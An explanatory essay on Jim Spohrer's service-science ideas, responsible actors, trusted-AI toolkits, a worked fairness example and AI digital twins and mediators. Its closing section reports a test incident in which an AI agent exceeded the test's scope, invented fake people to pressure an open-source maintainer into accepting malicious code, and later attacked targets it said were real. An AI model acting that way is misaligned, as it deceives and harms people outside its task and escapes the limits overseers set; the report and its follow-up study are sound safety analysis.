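# Jim Spohrer on trustworthy AI, responsible actors and AI governance

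## Who is Jim Spohrer, and what does he mean by a responsible actor?

Jim Spohrer (born around 1956) is a computer scientist who helped found service science, the study of how people and organisations do things for one another, and later directed IBM's open-source work on artificial intelligence. He approaches the risks of AI by starting with the people, businesses, universities and governments that use it, whereas much writing on the subject starts with the machine. He calls these users responsible actors, and expects them to keep AI's harms in check if they invest wisely in skills, trust and better institutions. Much of his argument therefore depends on what a responsible actor is, but he has set out his views mostly in short papers, talks and blog posts, and never fully defines the term in one place.

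After a physics degree at MIT, Spohrer worked on speech recognition at Verbex, a Massachusetts company, from 1978 to 1982, according to his CV, *Jim Spohrer Dossier* (2020). He then earned a doctorate in AI at Yale, simulating student programmers for his thesis, and spent most of the 1990s at Apple building software for learning. In 2002, when IBM's service revenue overtook its hardware and software sales combined, he took charge of the company's new service research group. From 2017 he ran IBM's open-source AI group, where he worked on trusted AI, by which he means AI that is fair, explainable and secure against attack. He retired in 2021. He also sat on the founding board of the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals (ISSIP), which brings together companies and academics who work on service.

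### What counts as service

Economists have usually defined "services" as whatever is left of the economy after farming and manufacturing. In *The Service System Is the Basic Abstraction of Service Science*, Maglio, Vargo and colleagues (2008), including Spohrer, trace this habit to Adam Smith, who considered labour productive only if it resulted in physical goods. By 2008 services made up 70 to 80 per cent of output and jobs in developed countries, which made the category too broad to be very useful.

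They instead define service by its purpose, as the application of resources, such as knowledge, for the benefit of another. In *Service in the humanity-centered AI era*, Spohrer (2023) extends "another" to include one's future self and future generations. The theory then covers learning, because a nurse who studies in the evening is serving her future self.

The definition comes from service-dominant logic, a theory that the marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch published in 2004. Lusch gave Spohrer a copy of their article at a meeting at IBM that year, and Spohrer remembers thinking it "100x better" than the paper he and his colleague Paul Maglio had in hand. The theory's central claim is that all exchange is an exchange of service for service. Someone who buys a washing machine, for example, is buying the use of engineers' knowledge, which the machine delivers. Vargo and Lusch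 argue that a firm can only offer value, which the customer helps create and judges. Service researchers call this value co-creation. Spohrer more often talks of win-win interaction, an exchange that leaves all parties better off.

If both sides create value, the old division between producers and consumers stops making sense, so service science uses a neutral term, "service system", for the parties. Vargo and Lusch (2017) quote Maglio and Spohrer's suggestion that service-dominant logic "may be" the philosophical foundation of service science, with the service system as its basic construct. Their caution was justified, since Maglio and colleagues themselves describe service-dominant logic as a mindset and say the theory still has to be built. Fifteen years later, Spohrer still hoped to make the discipline "less nebulous" to outsiders, and *Service Science* (2026), from the business school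 association AACSB, describes business education as still largely product-centred. It seems safest to treat service science as a vocabulary for describing exchanges rather than a body of tested results.

Spohrer says that service innovations often use new technology to expand what actors can do, new business models to increase the benefits, and new institutional arrangements to reduce the harms. Institutions here are formal rules, social norms and cultural meanings, as Siltaloppi, Koskela-Huotari and Vargo (2016) explain, and an institutional arrangement is a set of them that fit together. For example, a hospital's licence, its professional code and its patients' expectations of privacy would form an institutional arrangement.

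### How one idea covers a person and a nation

Maglio and colleagues define a service system as a changing configuration of people, organisations, shared information and technology that creates value with other service systems. In *Welcome to Our Declaration of Interdependence*, Spohrer (2009) estimated that most people deal with more than forty service systems every day, including utilities, banks, schools and shops.

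The 2008 paper sorts the resources inside a service system by whether they are physical and whether they have rights. People are physical and have legal rights. Organisations also have legal rights but are conceptual. Technology is physical, shared information is conceptual, and both count as property. An AI system would be property under this scheme, though Spohrer has since considered other possibilities.

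A single person is the smallest service system, and the paper suggests measuring larger ones by the number of people in them. *Fundamentals of Services*, Pineda and Lawson's reference article for systems engineers, adopts Spohrer's hierarchy, which runs from the single person to the nation. Each level nests inside larger ones. *Three Frameworks for Service Research* treats homes, hospitals, cities and nations as systems that look after the people inside them and depend heavily on shared rules.

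A group, however large, is an actor only if someone can make decisions for it. Maglio and colleagues give the example of the contractors who build a house. Together they may be only a building resource, but they become a service system once a general contractor or a committee of their own can make an offer, agree to terms and judge whether the result was worth having. A person can do all this alone, while a nation does it through a government, which lets it sign a treaty, owe money or break a promise much as a person can. This is the strongest part of the idea because it gives a reason to put a person and a nation in the same class and to leave out a crowd.

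The same paper separates formal service systems, which have legal rights and responsibilities (a business has to file a tax return), from informal ones, which may not (a family deciding whose turn it is to do a chore). The term "responsible actors" grew out of this distinction by way of "responsible entities". Spohrer's keynote paper of March 2021, *Service innovation roadmaps and responsible entities learning*, uses the earlier phrase, by which he means people, businesses, universities and governments. That year he gave a longer list, including families and cities, in *Service Science & Service Innovation* on his blog, service-science.info. By 2022 "entities" had changed to "actors". *Service in the AI Era*, by Spohrer, Maglio and colleagues, addresses "all responsible actors" and describes people as physical actors and organisations as virtual ones. The new noun probably came from service-dominant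 logic, which already used the phrase "economic and social actors"; Vargo was one of the book's authors.

In 2023 Spohrer wrote of "responsible multi-scale actors with legal status", where "multi-scale" means anything from one person to a government. Legal status narrows the class. A family gives and gets service, but in most places the law deals with its members and not with the family as a unit, so the families on the 2021 list would seem not to qualify. The wording is not a slip, since later in the paper he again describes multi-scale actors as "legal entities", which fits the formal service systems of 2008. But the phrase appears in a long sentence about what else the discipline might have been called, so it should not be given too much weight.

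### How responsible actors learn

Spohrer mostly wants these actors to learn, and he treats learning as an investment. His starting point is a 1991 paper in which the organisation theorist James March argued that organisations divide their effort between exploiting what they already know and exploring what they do not. Spohrer and Maglio turned March's two options into three, which Spohrer calls run, transform and innovate. IBM had used a version of the scheme in the late 1990s and early 2000s to grow its service business.

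Run is routine work. An actor learns little from it, mostly when something goes wrong and needs repair. Transform means finding someone who does the job better and copying what they do. Innovate means working out a practice that nobody has yet. Transform is the useful addition, because a practice can be new to the clinic that copies it but familiar everywhere else, and copying is much easier than inventing.

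The plan goes into a service innovation roadmap, which Spohrer describes as a modified business model canvas. A company uses the original canvas to set out its customers, costs and income on one page, while the roadmap sets out investments in learning. A person or a nation can keep one. The roadmap is meant to show how an entity divides its effort, because he thinks most entities do this without noticing and learn less as a result.

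In an invented example, a clinic sets aside 100 staff hours a month for working with a new AI tool that drafts appointment notes. All the figures are made up, and Spohrer does not recommend any particular ratio.

| | Month 1 | Month 4 | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 70 hours | 60 hours | Produce notes with the tool, check every draft, correct mistakes |
| Transform | 20 hours | 20 hours | Visit a clinic that has used the tool for a year, copy its error checklist, train colleagues |
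| Innovate | 10 hours | 20 hours | Try out plain-language summaries for patients, which no clinic they know of offers |

By the fourth month the copied checklist has made checking faster, and the original routine work takes 55 hours instead of 70. The clinic puts 5 of the 15 freed hours into notes for extra appointments, which brings run to 60, and the other 10 into the patient summaries. Without a roadmap, all 15 would probably have gone into extra appointments without anyone deciding that they should, though that might have been the right use of them. The roadmap can also address a danger Spohrer raises, that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose their skills, which he describes as a kind of over-investment in routine. The clinic could reserve a few hours for writing notes without AI.

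It is unclear how much roadmaps would help. Spohrer presents them as a research direction and does not report on any organisation that did better for having one. He proposes testing them by simulating a large number of actors as they adapt their strategies, running the model millions of times, and seeing which futures result. He says this would not be a forecast. On service-science.info, he wrote that prediction is impossible because actors change their strategies while they interact, but that policy could still make some of the possible futures more likely.

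A more basic gap is that a roadmap records where the hours go but not whom they benefit. Suppose the clinic copies from its neighbour a way of prompting the tool so that the notes justify higher bills. Those hours would belong under "transform", just as the hours spent on the checklist did, even though the clinic would be deliberately learning to cheat.

### Answerable, or well behaved?

Whether such a clinic would still be a responsible actor depends on which of two ordinary meanings of "responsible" is intended. BBVA OpenMind's *Technology and the Burden of Responsibility* has examples of both: corporations are responsible to their investors and governments to their citizens, while consumers hear that they should be responsible users of technology. In the first sense, a responsible actor is one from whom someone can demand an account, and in the second it is one who behaves well. A company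 can be answerable without behaving well. For example, a registered firm that sells a fraudulent investment app has directors and an address, and its victims can sue it. The law makes companies answerable in large part because some of them will behave like this.

Spohrer tends to use "responsible" to mean answerable. He lists individuals, businesses, universities and governments as responsible actors without requiring good conduct. These are legal entities, but so is a fraudulent firm. He also urges a future in which all responsible actors "aim to become better, more trusted and trustworthy" versions of themselves, and says that most of the legal entities he has in mind have some such goal. If responsible actors were trustworthy by definition, he would not need to urge this or say "most".

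When Spohrer describes what a responsible actor does, he means good conduct. He writes that "as a responsible actor" he always checks what an AI tool has generated, never passes it off as his own work, and names the tool, the date and the exact prompts. No law required most of that in early 2023. On service-science.info he writes that being responsible "means becoming more conscious and explicit about learning investments", which differs from both ordinary meanings. This reads better as advice than as a definition. Taken literally, it would include a clinic that carefully plans its overbilling and exclude most of the entities he calls responsible, since he also believes that most of them make these investments unconsciously.

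Spohrer contrasts responsible actors with bad actors, people who use technology to gain at others' expense, and he worries about what bad actors can do with AI. This contrast is the strongest reason to read "responsible" as "behaving well". If the word only meant "answerable", a fraudster, who is an individual with legal status, would be both a responsible actor and a bad actor. But if responsible actors are by definition those who behave well, "Responsible actors will use AI wisely" is close to true by definition. It becomes a much bolder claim, and a real prediction about the world, if responsible actors are all the people and organizations that the law can reach. Spohrer's optimism is only interesting on this bolder reading, so readers should watch for places where the safer one replaces it.

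Spohrer's earlier work suggests that "responsible actor" can simply mean a party that others can hold to account, while good or bad is judged for each interaction, including its effects on people outside it. That is probably the most useful reading of Spohrer, even though he does not keep to it. In the 2021 keynote he describes malicious use as too many people investing in win-lose interactions, which places the fault in the interaction rather than in a separate kind of actor. The 2008 paper by Maglio and colleagues had gone further, listing ten ways in which a meeting between two service systems can end, from a promise kept to a crime that goes unpunished. In one of their cases, a homeowner agrees to sell to an organisation that resettles refugee families, and the neighbours sue because they fear for the value of their houses. Buyer and seller are both content but the neighbours object,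 and it would be silly to sort the three into responsible actors and bad ones.

The definition depends heavily on whether actors can be held to account in practice. This varies with scale, which using one term for both persons and nations tends to obscure. A patient who finds the padded bill can complain to a regulator or go to court, while someone harmed by a foreign government's use of AI has far fewer options. In one of the ten endings in the 2008 paper, an intruder is never caught. He had the same legal responsibilities as anyone else, but they didn't help the person whose house he was in.

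## What makes an AI system trustworthy, in his account?

Spohrer's account of trust covers both organizations that the law can hold responsible, such as a clinic or a bank, and the software they use, which nobody can sue. In slides from 2023, he pairs trust between actors who create value together, such as a patient and a clinic, with trust in machines that are secure, fair and explainable. CogWorld's *Jim Spohrer*, a think tank's profile of him, gives his focus as "Trusted AI and Trusted Services", which is much the same pairing.

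Trusting a service provider is different from trusting a machine. A patient who trusts a clinic expects it to keep its promises and to put things right when it fails. Trusting a machine is more like trusting a bridge to hold. A careful doctor may use a bad tool, and a firm that overbills may use an excellent one. Spohrer's prediction about trust concerns the providers. He wrote in 2023 that AI will not replace them, but that trusted providers who use AI "well and responsibly" will replace those who don't. He offers no evidence for this, and a cheap provider whom people don't much trust might also do well.

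### The qualities of a trusted machine

The plainest definitions of the machine qualities come from the Trusted AI committee of LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI and data projects. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software. LF AI & Data lists Spohrer in the committee's working group. The committee divided the subject into four kinds of methods.

Fairness methods detect and reduce bias in data and models. For example, a hiring model trained on a firm's past choices may mark women down because the firm used to hire mostly men. Robustness, which is the security part of Spohrer's list, covers tampering. An attacker might alter a few pixels in the scan of a cheque, too few for a clerk to notice, so that a model misreads the amount. Explainability methods help people understand why a model gave a particular result, and the committee ties this to people's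 roles. A refused borrower wants to know what to change, while an auditor wants to know whether the bank followed its own procedure. The committee's last category, lineage, which Spohrer's usual list leaves out, means keeping track of where data and models came from.

His list also leaves out accuracy. A model that decides which patients a doctor should see first could treat every group alike, resist tampering and explain each decision, and still be wrong about who is ill. Spohrer seems to have noticed this omission after ChatGPT was released. In the 2023 paper he wanted such systems to make fewer false statements and to be harder for bad actors to exploit, "in short more trusted". This idea of trust is broader than the three qualities and more useful for language models.

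### The tools IBM offered

While Spohrer was running IBM's open-source AI work, the company released free toolkits for all three qualities. The best known, AI Fairness 360, came out in 2018. The paper of the same name (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 70 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. Some of the algorithms adjust the data before a model learns from it, some change how the model learns, and some correct its predictions afterwards. The last kind is the easiest to add to an existing system because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

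The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets developers test their models by attacking them. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), it works with classifiers built in most popular machine-learning libraries and lets developers combine defences, such as training a model on hostile examples and screening inputs while it runs. The third toolkit, AI Explainability 360, provides algorithms that make a model's decisions easier to follow. SiliconANGLE's *IBM donates machine learning tooling to enable ‘responsible’ AI* (2020) notes that it also helps developers check a model for bias or weakness, which is easier when they know how the model reached a conclusion.

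Spohrer's documented part in this is institutional, and he is not one of the AI Fairness 360 paper's 18 authors. He became chair of the technical council of what is now LF AI & Data in May 2020, according to LF AI Foundation's *Welcome LF AI Newly Elected Leaders* (2020). On June 18 the council approved IBM's proposal to hand over the three toolkits. Spohrer was an IBM director at the time, so the approval is not much of an independent endorsement, though such overlap is ordinary in open-source foundations, where the largest corporate members each appoint a voting member.

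Tools like these also need upkeep, because attackers find new methods and the libraries the tools depend on keep changing. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) found 28 such projects on GitHub, of which only five were still active in January 2026. They counted a project as inactive if nobody had changed its main code for 180 days, though an inactive project can still be useful. They estimated that half of projects become inactive within about three and a half years. Most of the tools were for deep learning models and for attacks that alter a model's inputs, with less support for language models. A bank that relies on an old test to support its claim to be secure is therefore relying on somebody to keep maintaining that test.

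### One fairness measure, worked through

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and two groups of 100 people apply. The model approves 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. One of the measures in AI Fairness 360, disparate impact, divides the second group's approval rate by the first group's:

0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5

Perfect equality would give 1, and a common threshold for concern is 0.8, so this model fails badly.

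Now add what would have happened if everyone had received a loan. All the figures are invented.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would have repaid | 80 | 40 |
| Approved, all of whom repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, as a share of those who would have repaid | 75% | 75% |

The same decisions are perfectly fair on another measure in the toolkit, equal opportunity difference, because creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in either group. The bank may not be able to calculate this measure accurately, though, since it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Bellamy and colleagues include so many measures because they think no single one suits every context, and they cite a proof that no system can satisfy all definitions of fairness at once. Somebody has to choose which measure to use, based on knowledge of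 the subject and a view about what fairness is for.

The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment guidance, under which certain federal agencies "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) traces what happens when programmers turn this rule into a general measure. They treat evidence of disparate impact as its definition, apply the threshold outside employment, and leave out the enforcement agency that would investigate.

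The bank could also easily pass the test without helping anyone. Approving 18 more people in the second group would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. But the bank could instead leave the second group alone and approve only 37 people in the first, for a ratio of 0.81. Then 23 people would lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody would gain. The measure would improve even though the result is plainly worse by Spohrer's own standard of win-win interaction.

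The calculation leaves out other facts about the bank. The bank might have put its branches where the first group lives, so that many people in the second never applied, or it might charge the two groups different interest rates. The calculation also doesn't show whether a refused applicant can reach an employee with the power to reverse the decision, or whether a manager who sees a ratio of 0.5 will do anything about it. These are matters of trust between actors, which a fair model can't provide for the bank.

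*LF AI & Data Announces Principles for Trusted AI* (Roy, 2021) lists the Linux Foundation's eight principles for trusted AI: reproducibility, robustness, equitability, privacy, explainability, accountability, transparency and security. Spohrer was not in the eight-person working group that wrote them, but the technical council approved them, and LF AI & Data lists him as the council's chair in early 2021. The principles are therefore evidence of what his council was willing to endorse, though not of his own wording.

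The important addition is accountability, which requires "AI and people behind the AI" to explain, justify and take responsibility for what the AI does. Including the AI itself is odd, since a model cannot pay compensation or lose its licence, and the 2008 scheme that Spohrer wrote with Maglio and colleagues classes technology as property. The fairness ratio lacks the requirement that the people behind the AI be accountable. However, the announcement only invited projects to adopt the principles. The Trusted AI committee had also planned a badge or certificate for projects that met its guidelines, which would have given outsiders something to check. LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI* reports that in February 2024, after Spohrer had retired from IBM, the foundation merged the committee into a group working on responsible AI.

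### Checking the work and saying so

Spohrer's own rule for using AI is more demanding than the principles in one respect, because it sets out what a person should do. He checks the output, never passes it off as his own, and names the tool, date and prompts. He also reports what the tool produced and what he had to verify or change.

In one example he gives, someone emailed him to ask for a short blog post and a picture on "AI Upskilling", his term for learning to use AI well and understand its limits. He pasted the request into ChatGPT and got an essay he found bland. He then had ChatGPT write a prompt for DALL-E, an image generator, which made the picture. All this took about ten minutes. Afterward he rewrote the post from scratch and told his readers what the tools could and could not do for him.

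A record like this explains how a person used a tool, not how the tool arrived at its answer. Readers can see which parts to doubt and whom to blame. They may not be able to repeat the result, because the same prompt can produce different text the next day and companies keep replacing their models. This is a good reason to include the date.

The rule is honest and sensible for an essay, but it is harder to apply to high-volume work, where people are most tempted to use AI. Spohrer could judge the essay on AI upskilling because he knows the subject, and he had time to write another. A loan officer with 400 model decisions to approve in a morning has neither advantage. She might still sign a statement that she had checked them all, which would leave a reassuring record of checks that nobody had really made. A bank could do better by having staff thoroughly examine a random sample and publishing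 how many mistakes they find, though Spohrer does not propose this.

### Energy, errors and ethics

In 2025 Spohrer listed energy, errors and ethics as problems that AI had yet to solve. Only errors directly affect whether a user can rely on a machine's answer, but energy and ethics also matter if people other than the user are to trust AI.

His 2023 paper is most specific about energy. He says the brain performs roughly a billion billion computations per second on about 20 watts, while AI supercomputers of that speed need a million times more power, or about 20 megawatts. The figure for the brain is a rough estimate, so the exact ratio is uncertain. A clinic and its patient may both be pleased with an AI tool while powering it harms people who live near the power station or those who inherit the climate. Spohrer counts future generations among the people whom service should benefit, so he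 has to take this harm into account, and he argues that the energy system will have to change as AI spreads.

He is less precise about ethics. The 2023 paper mentions the privacy of people whose behaviour online platforms model, and how bad actors might use AI. A developer couldn't fix either problem in the model the way they might fix a wrong answer. A platform that predicts its customers' behaviour well is working as intended, and whether customers should mind depends on what its operator does with the predictions.

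### Do language models only mimic reasoning?

Spohrer also holds that language models mimic reasoning. If he means that they produce text that looks like an argument but can't be relied on to be one, the claim is testable. Models should do worst on long chains of new steps, where a single mistake ruins the result and there is no finished argument to imitate.

In November 2026 AI did very well on a task of this kind. Anthropic's AI model Claude, working with the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after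 its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But there was no earlier proof to copy, and it is hard to see what "mimic" adds if the imitation can settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to settle. The proof also makes Spohrer's remark on becoming chair in 2020, that AI "is hard, and will take decades to solve", look too cautious about mathematics, although he did not say what solving AI would involve.

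He could reply that he was talking about what goes on inside the models, and that a correct result doesn't show that they think as people do. That may be true, but the claim then doesn't help a user decide when to rely on a model.

Results on much easier questions support his caution better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published four days after the proof appeared, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for models by building it from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The results are therefore only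 weak evidence that models cannot reason, but much stronger evidence that one right answer does not guarantee the next. This matters to a clinic that uses the same tool all day.

The proof and the exam are compatible because nobody had to trust Claude to trust the proof. Lean would have rejected a false step no matter who wrote it. Spohrer's habit of checking everything serves the same purpose, but checking by hand is slower and less reliable. Some parts of service work can be checked almost mechanically, such as whether the doses in a prescription add up. But someone who was in the room has to read an appointment note to check that it is faithful to what the patient said.

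## Can an AI act for a person, and who then answers for it?

A person can read an AI's draft before using it, but has much less chance to check an AI that acts for them. Spohrer has described AI in both roles. In his 2023 paper, he calls it "a tool (i.e., resource)" that helps people and organisations give and get better service. In his 2021 keynote, he looked forty years ahead to mediators "that we trust to negotiate and make certain decisions on our behalf".

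These descriptions are compatible up to a point, since software can act for someone and still be their property. A standing order pays the rent every month, in an amount and on a date the tenant chose, and nobody thinks of it as more than a tool. But a mediator that negotiated the lease would agree to terms the tenant had never seen, and if those terms were bad, it would be hard to say whose decision that was.

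### From tool to mediator

Spohrer expects AI to progress through five roles. In this invented example, a patient thinks her clinic has overcharged her.

| Role | What the AI might do about the bill |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add up the charges she types in |
| Assistant | Draft a letter of complaint when she asks for one |
| Collaborator | Notice a charge for a test she never had, and work out with her how to raise it |
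| Coach | Advise her to complain to the clinic now, knowing that she puts off arguments, and to try the regulator if that fails |
| Mediator | Negotiate with the clinic and accept a lower bill for her |

In slides from November 2025, Spohrer rates each role on its models of four things: the task and the world, itself, its user, and institutions. Only the coach and the mediator have any model of institutions, meaning laws, rules and norms.

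A likely reason is that the simpler roles leave it to the user to know the rules. If the assistant's letter threatens a lawsuit the patient has no right to bring, she or a friend may notice before she sends it. The coach's advice is good only if the regulator handles such complaints. The mediator also has to know whether the clerk is authorized to reduce the bill, and whether accepting the reduction means giving up the right to complain later. A mistake about either could bind the patient before she hears of it.

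A mediator who knows the rules may still be untrustworthy, since a good swindler knows them too. Spohrer seems to accept this. In *Service System Evolution in the Era of AI*, on service-science.info, he describes the progression as one of both capability and trust, and says AI has to earn that trust. He asks readers whom they trust today to make decisions for them, and suggests a doctor, a lawyer or a spouse.

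The doctor and the lawyer are less encouraging examples than he may have intended. People trust a lawyer partly because she can lose her licence and a client can sue her. An AI mediator has no licence. Its record is also a less reliable guide than hers, because its maker can replace the underlying model overnight, and a year of good bargains by the old version is only limited evidence about the new one.

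### A hundred digital workers

Spohrer expects people to have more than one such system. He and Haluk Demirkan of Amazon wrote *Talent Management* (2025) for INFORMS, an association of operations researchers. They use "digital workers" to mean AI systems that take on tasks for someone and may progress through the same five roles. They expect digital workers to have humanlike memory for past events by 2035, and write that "many engineers" predict each person may have 100 of them by 2055. They cite a 2017 paper by Spohrer and two colleagues for that prediction, so it is better read as his own forecast than as a survey of engineers.

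Demirkan and Spohrer advise organisations to automate tasks, not jobs, and to keep a "human in the loop". They think AI suits narrowly defined problems, while people are better at finding new problems and at work that needs empathy or judgement. This is sensible advice for designing a job, but it protects jobs less than it seems to. If AI takes over half the tasks of ten billing clerks, a clinic can give all ten more interesting work or keep only five.

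Keeping a person in the loop also gets harder as the number of workers grows, and the owner soon has the same problem as the loan officer with 400 decisions to approve. If each of the 100 workers makes 20 decisions a day that someone should check, a person who spent eight hours only on checking would have about 14 seconds for each decision.

Demirkan and Spohrer compare the owner of many digital workers to a farmer with many plants and animals. They don't apply the comparison to liability, but it is useful there. A farmer can't approve everything a herd does, but when the cattle trample a neighbour's crops, the neighbour expects the farmer to pay. Unlike cattle, however, digital workers might sign contracts in their owner's name. The INFORMS article calls for new "accountability standards" in a passage about hiring and keeping skilled staff, but doesn't specify what they should be.

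### A copy of oneself

The most personal of these systems would be an AI digital twin, a software model of a person that is updated as the person changes. In the 2021 keynote, Spohrer uses "cognitive mediators" and "digital twins" almost interchangeably, but the two have different jobs. A twin should behave as its owner would, so an accurate twin of a poor negotiator would be bad at a mediator's job, which is to get its owner a good result.

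In *AI Digital Twins of People*, a 2024 post on service-science.info, Spohrer asks readers whether they want a digital twin of themselves in the world and considers four answers.

- **Never.** He is fairly sure that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot Eliza and taught him at MIT, would have said this. Weizenbaum worried that people could not reliably tell real from fake.
- **Not without my permission.** He points to Olga Loiek, who made a video about discovering that someone in China had cloned her.
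- **Maybe.** Technology amplifies good and bad actors alike, and he estimates that about half of new AI bills deal with unauthorised clones and deepfakes.
- **Yes.** This is his own answer.

He wants a twin mainly because he gets more requests to write, speak and mentor than he can accept, and dislikes refusing people who have helped him. Some friends might also like "a little bit" of him to remain after his death. His larger hope is that twins will improve communication, because he thinks many human problems come from having to exchange ideas slowly, word by word. Twins could rehearse a trillion possible conversations and pick the best few for their owners to have in person.

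This plan is hard to reconcile with the demand for permission. Spohrer expects his twin to contain smaller twins of everyone he knows, just as people carry mental models of their friends. Unlike a mental model, though, a digital twin could leak, and a company could copy or sell it. Someone who had answered "never" could still end up inside Spohrer's twin, and he doesn't say whether he would ask them first. The owner's privacy is at risk too, since Spohrer imagines the smartphone updating the twin with every minute of a person's life, including meals and sleep.

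Spohrer planned to have a rudimentary twin of himself by the time he turned 70 in 2026, built from his publications, presentations, videos and posts. He warned that it would not be very good at first. He has since experimented with one called JimTwin. He describes the danger of a twin that babbles plausible things in its owner's style without any check on whether they are true.

Larry Hiner, a reader of the post, put a question to "Digital Marshall", an AI version of a leadership coach, and pasted the answer into a comment. Spohrer liked the answer but wanted the AI to support each sentence with quotations from Marshall's own writing. The answer to a similar question with a request for citations gave two section titles and no quotations. It also referred to "my teachings", as if Marshall were writing. To find out whether Marshall held these views, a reader would still have had to look them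 up or ask him.

### When a twin gets its owner wrong

Suppose a student asks Spohrer's twin whether a $5,000 course is worth taking. The twin recommends it warmly and the student pays, but Spohrer thinks the course is worthless.

Spohrer doesn't say who should compensate the student. His rule of checking whatever an AI produces would prevent the mistake, but he wants the twin for requests he has no time to answer. He also writes on service-science.info that every service system "has a focal decision-making authority that is a person", such as a company's chief executive, but this doesn't settle whether that person should pay for the mistake.

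Spohrer's framework most naturally implies that the owner should answer to the student first. The owner has the twin as his property, put it to work, and gets the benefit. The student can find him but can't inspect the software. If a bad update caused the fault, the owner could then seek the money from the company that made the update. Warning the student that the twin is software and may be wrong would be fair, but it shouldn't excuse an owner who knew that the twin kept recommending bad courses.

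If a clone is unauthorised, the person who made it should answer for what it does. The person it imitates is a victim, along with anyone it deceives.

The most common problem may be a twin that was accurate when its owner approved it but has since gone out of date. Spohrer says he is changing faster than he can build a good model of himself. If he changed his mind about the course in March, the twin might go on giving his February opinion for years. An owner who expects this could have the twin date its opinions and stop giving old ones. After the owner's death, somebody else would have to decide when to switch it off.

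### A million votes a day

In one sentence of the 2024 post, Spohrer writes that new forms of government will be possible once a collective intelligence can "vote on a thousand issues a thousand times a day" through everyone's twins. This is his boldest suggestion for twins, but he gives no details, so it is better read as speculation than as a proposal.

Taken literally, it means up to a million votes per person per day. A twin that predicted its owner's view correctly 99 per cent of the time would still cast 10,000 wrong votes daily. An owner who spent one minute reviewing each vote would need almost two years, without sleep, to review one day's votes. Many twins would probably run on the same few models and make the same mistakes, so their errors would be less likely to cancel out across a population than random errors would. Whoever controlled those models could also shift a result without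 persuading any voters.

The suggestion also conflicts with Spohrer's account of government on service-science.info. He describes the American system as working at several speeds, with a president for fast decisions, a congress for longer debate, and a supreme court for changes in a society's values. Some of that slowness is useful, because people change their minds when they hear an argument. A twin that predicts its owner's views from past behaviour is likely to miss such a change, unless the owner has heard the argument too.

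Voting is also one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account. Twins might be more useful for advice. For example, an official could use them to predict whether a proposed road would anger people who live nearby. The residents could then say for themselves whether the prediction was right.

### Could an AI answer for itself?

If owners can't supervise their AI systems closely, one response would be to make the systems themselves responsible. In the conference paper *Technology as Actors in Service Systems*, Siddike, Hidaka and Kohda (2021) ask under what conditions a cognitive assistant, an AI system that helps people with mental work, "become[s] a responsible actor". They see such systems as gaining agency over time. Spohrer did not co-write this paper, though he, Siddike and Kohda wrote the 2017 paper behind the forecast of 100 digital workers. The question clearly comes from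 his circle, but the paper doesn't show how he would answer it.

Spohrer writes on his blog that an AI can be a cognitive system without being a service system, because a service system also has rights and responsibilities. He thinks a large enough population of a kind of entity has to reach a certain level of ability before society or business decides to grant it these. Others could then hold an individual AI accountable and reward or punish it, and it could become the decision-maker in a service system. On this view, an AI could become a responsible actor, but greater ability wouldn't be enough, because people would also have to decide to make it one.

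Ability seems a poor guide to that decision. Children have rights long before they have most adult responsibilities, and a company has both rights and responsibilities although it can't think apart from the people and machines in it. A company is answerable largely because it has something to lose. A fine takes money that the company owns and its managers want to keep. An AI has no money of its own, and deleting one copy might not affect a thousand others.

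If a mediator were legally responsible for its own actions, a clinic that used one to overbill its patients could blame the mediator. Spohrer doesn't discuss this risk, which could leave the patients with less protection than they have now. Any responsibility given to an AI would therefore have to be added to that of the people and companies behind it.

### An agent that deceived without instructions

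The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, set several models a security puzzle on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who had never agreed to deal with it, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

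AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt had also made the puzzle appear unsolvable within the rules, although the agent misbehaved in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

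The incident poses a problem for Spohrer's scale of roles. The agent tried to manipulate how open-source projects approve code, so it had at least a rough model of an institution, and it used that model against the people the institution protects. A high rating on institutions would therefore be a reason to watch a mediator more closely, unless there was separate evidence that it followed the institution's rules.

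Asking the AI whether an action is harmful would not be enough either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

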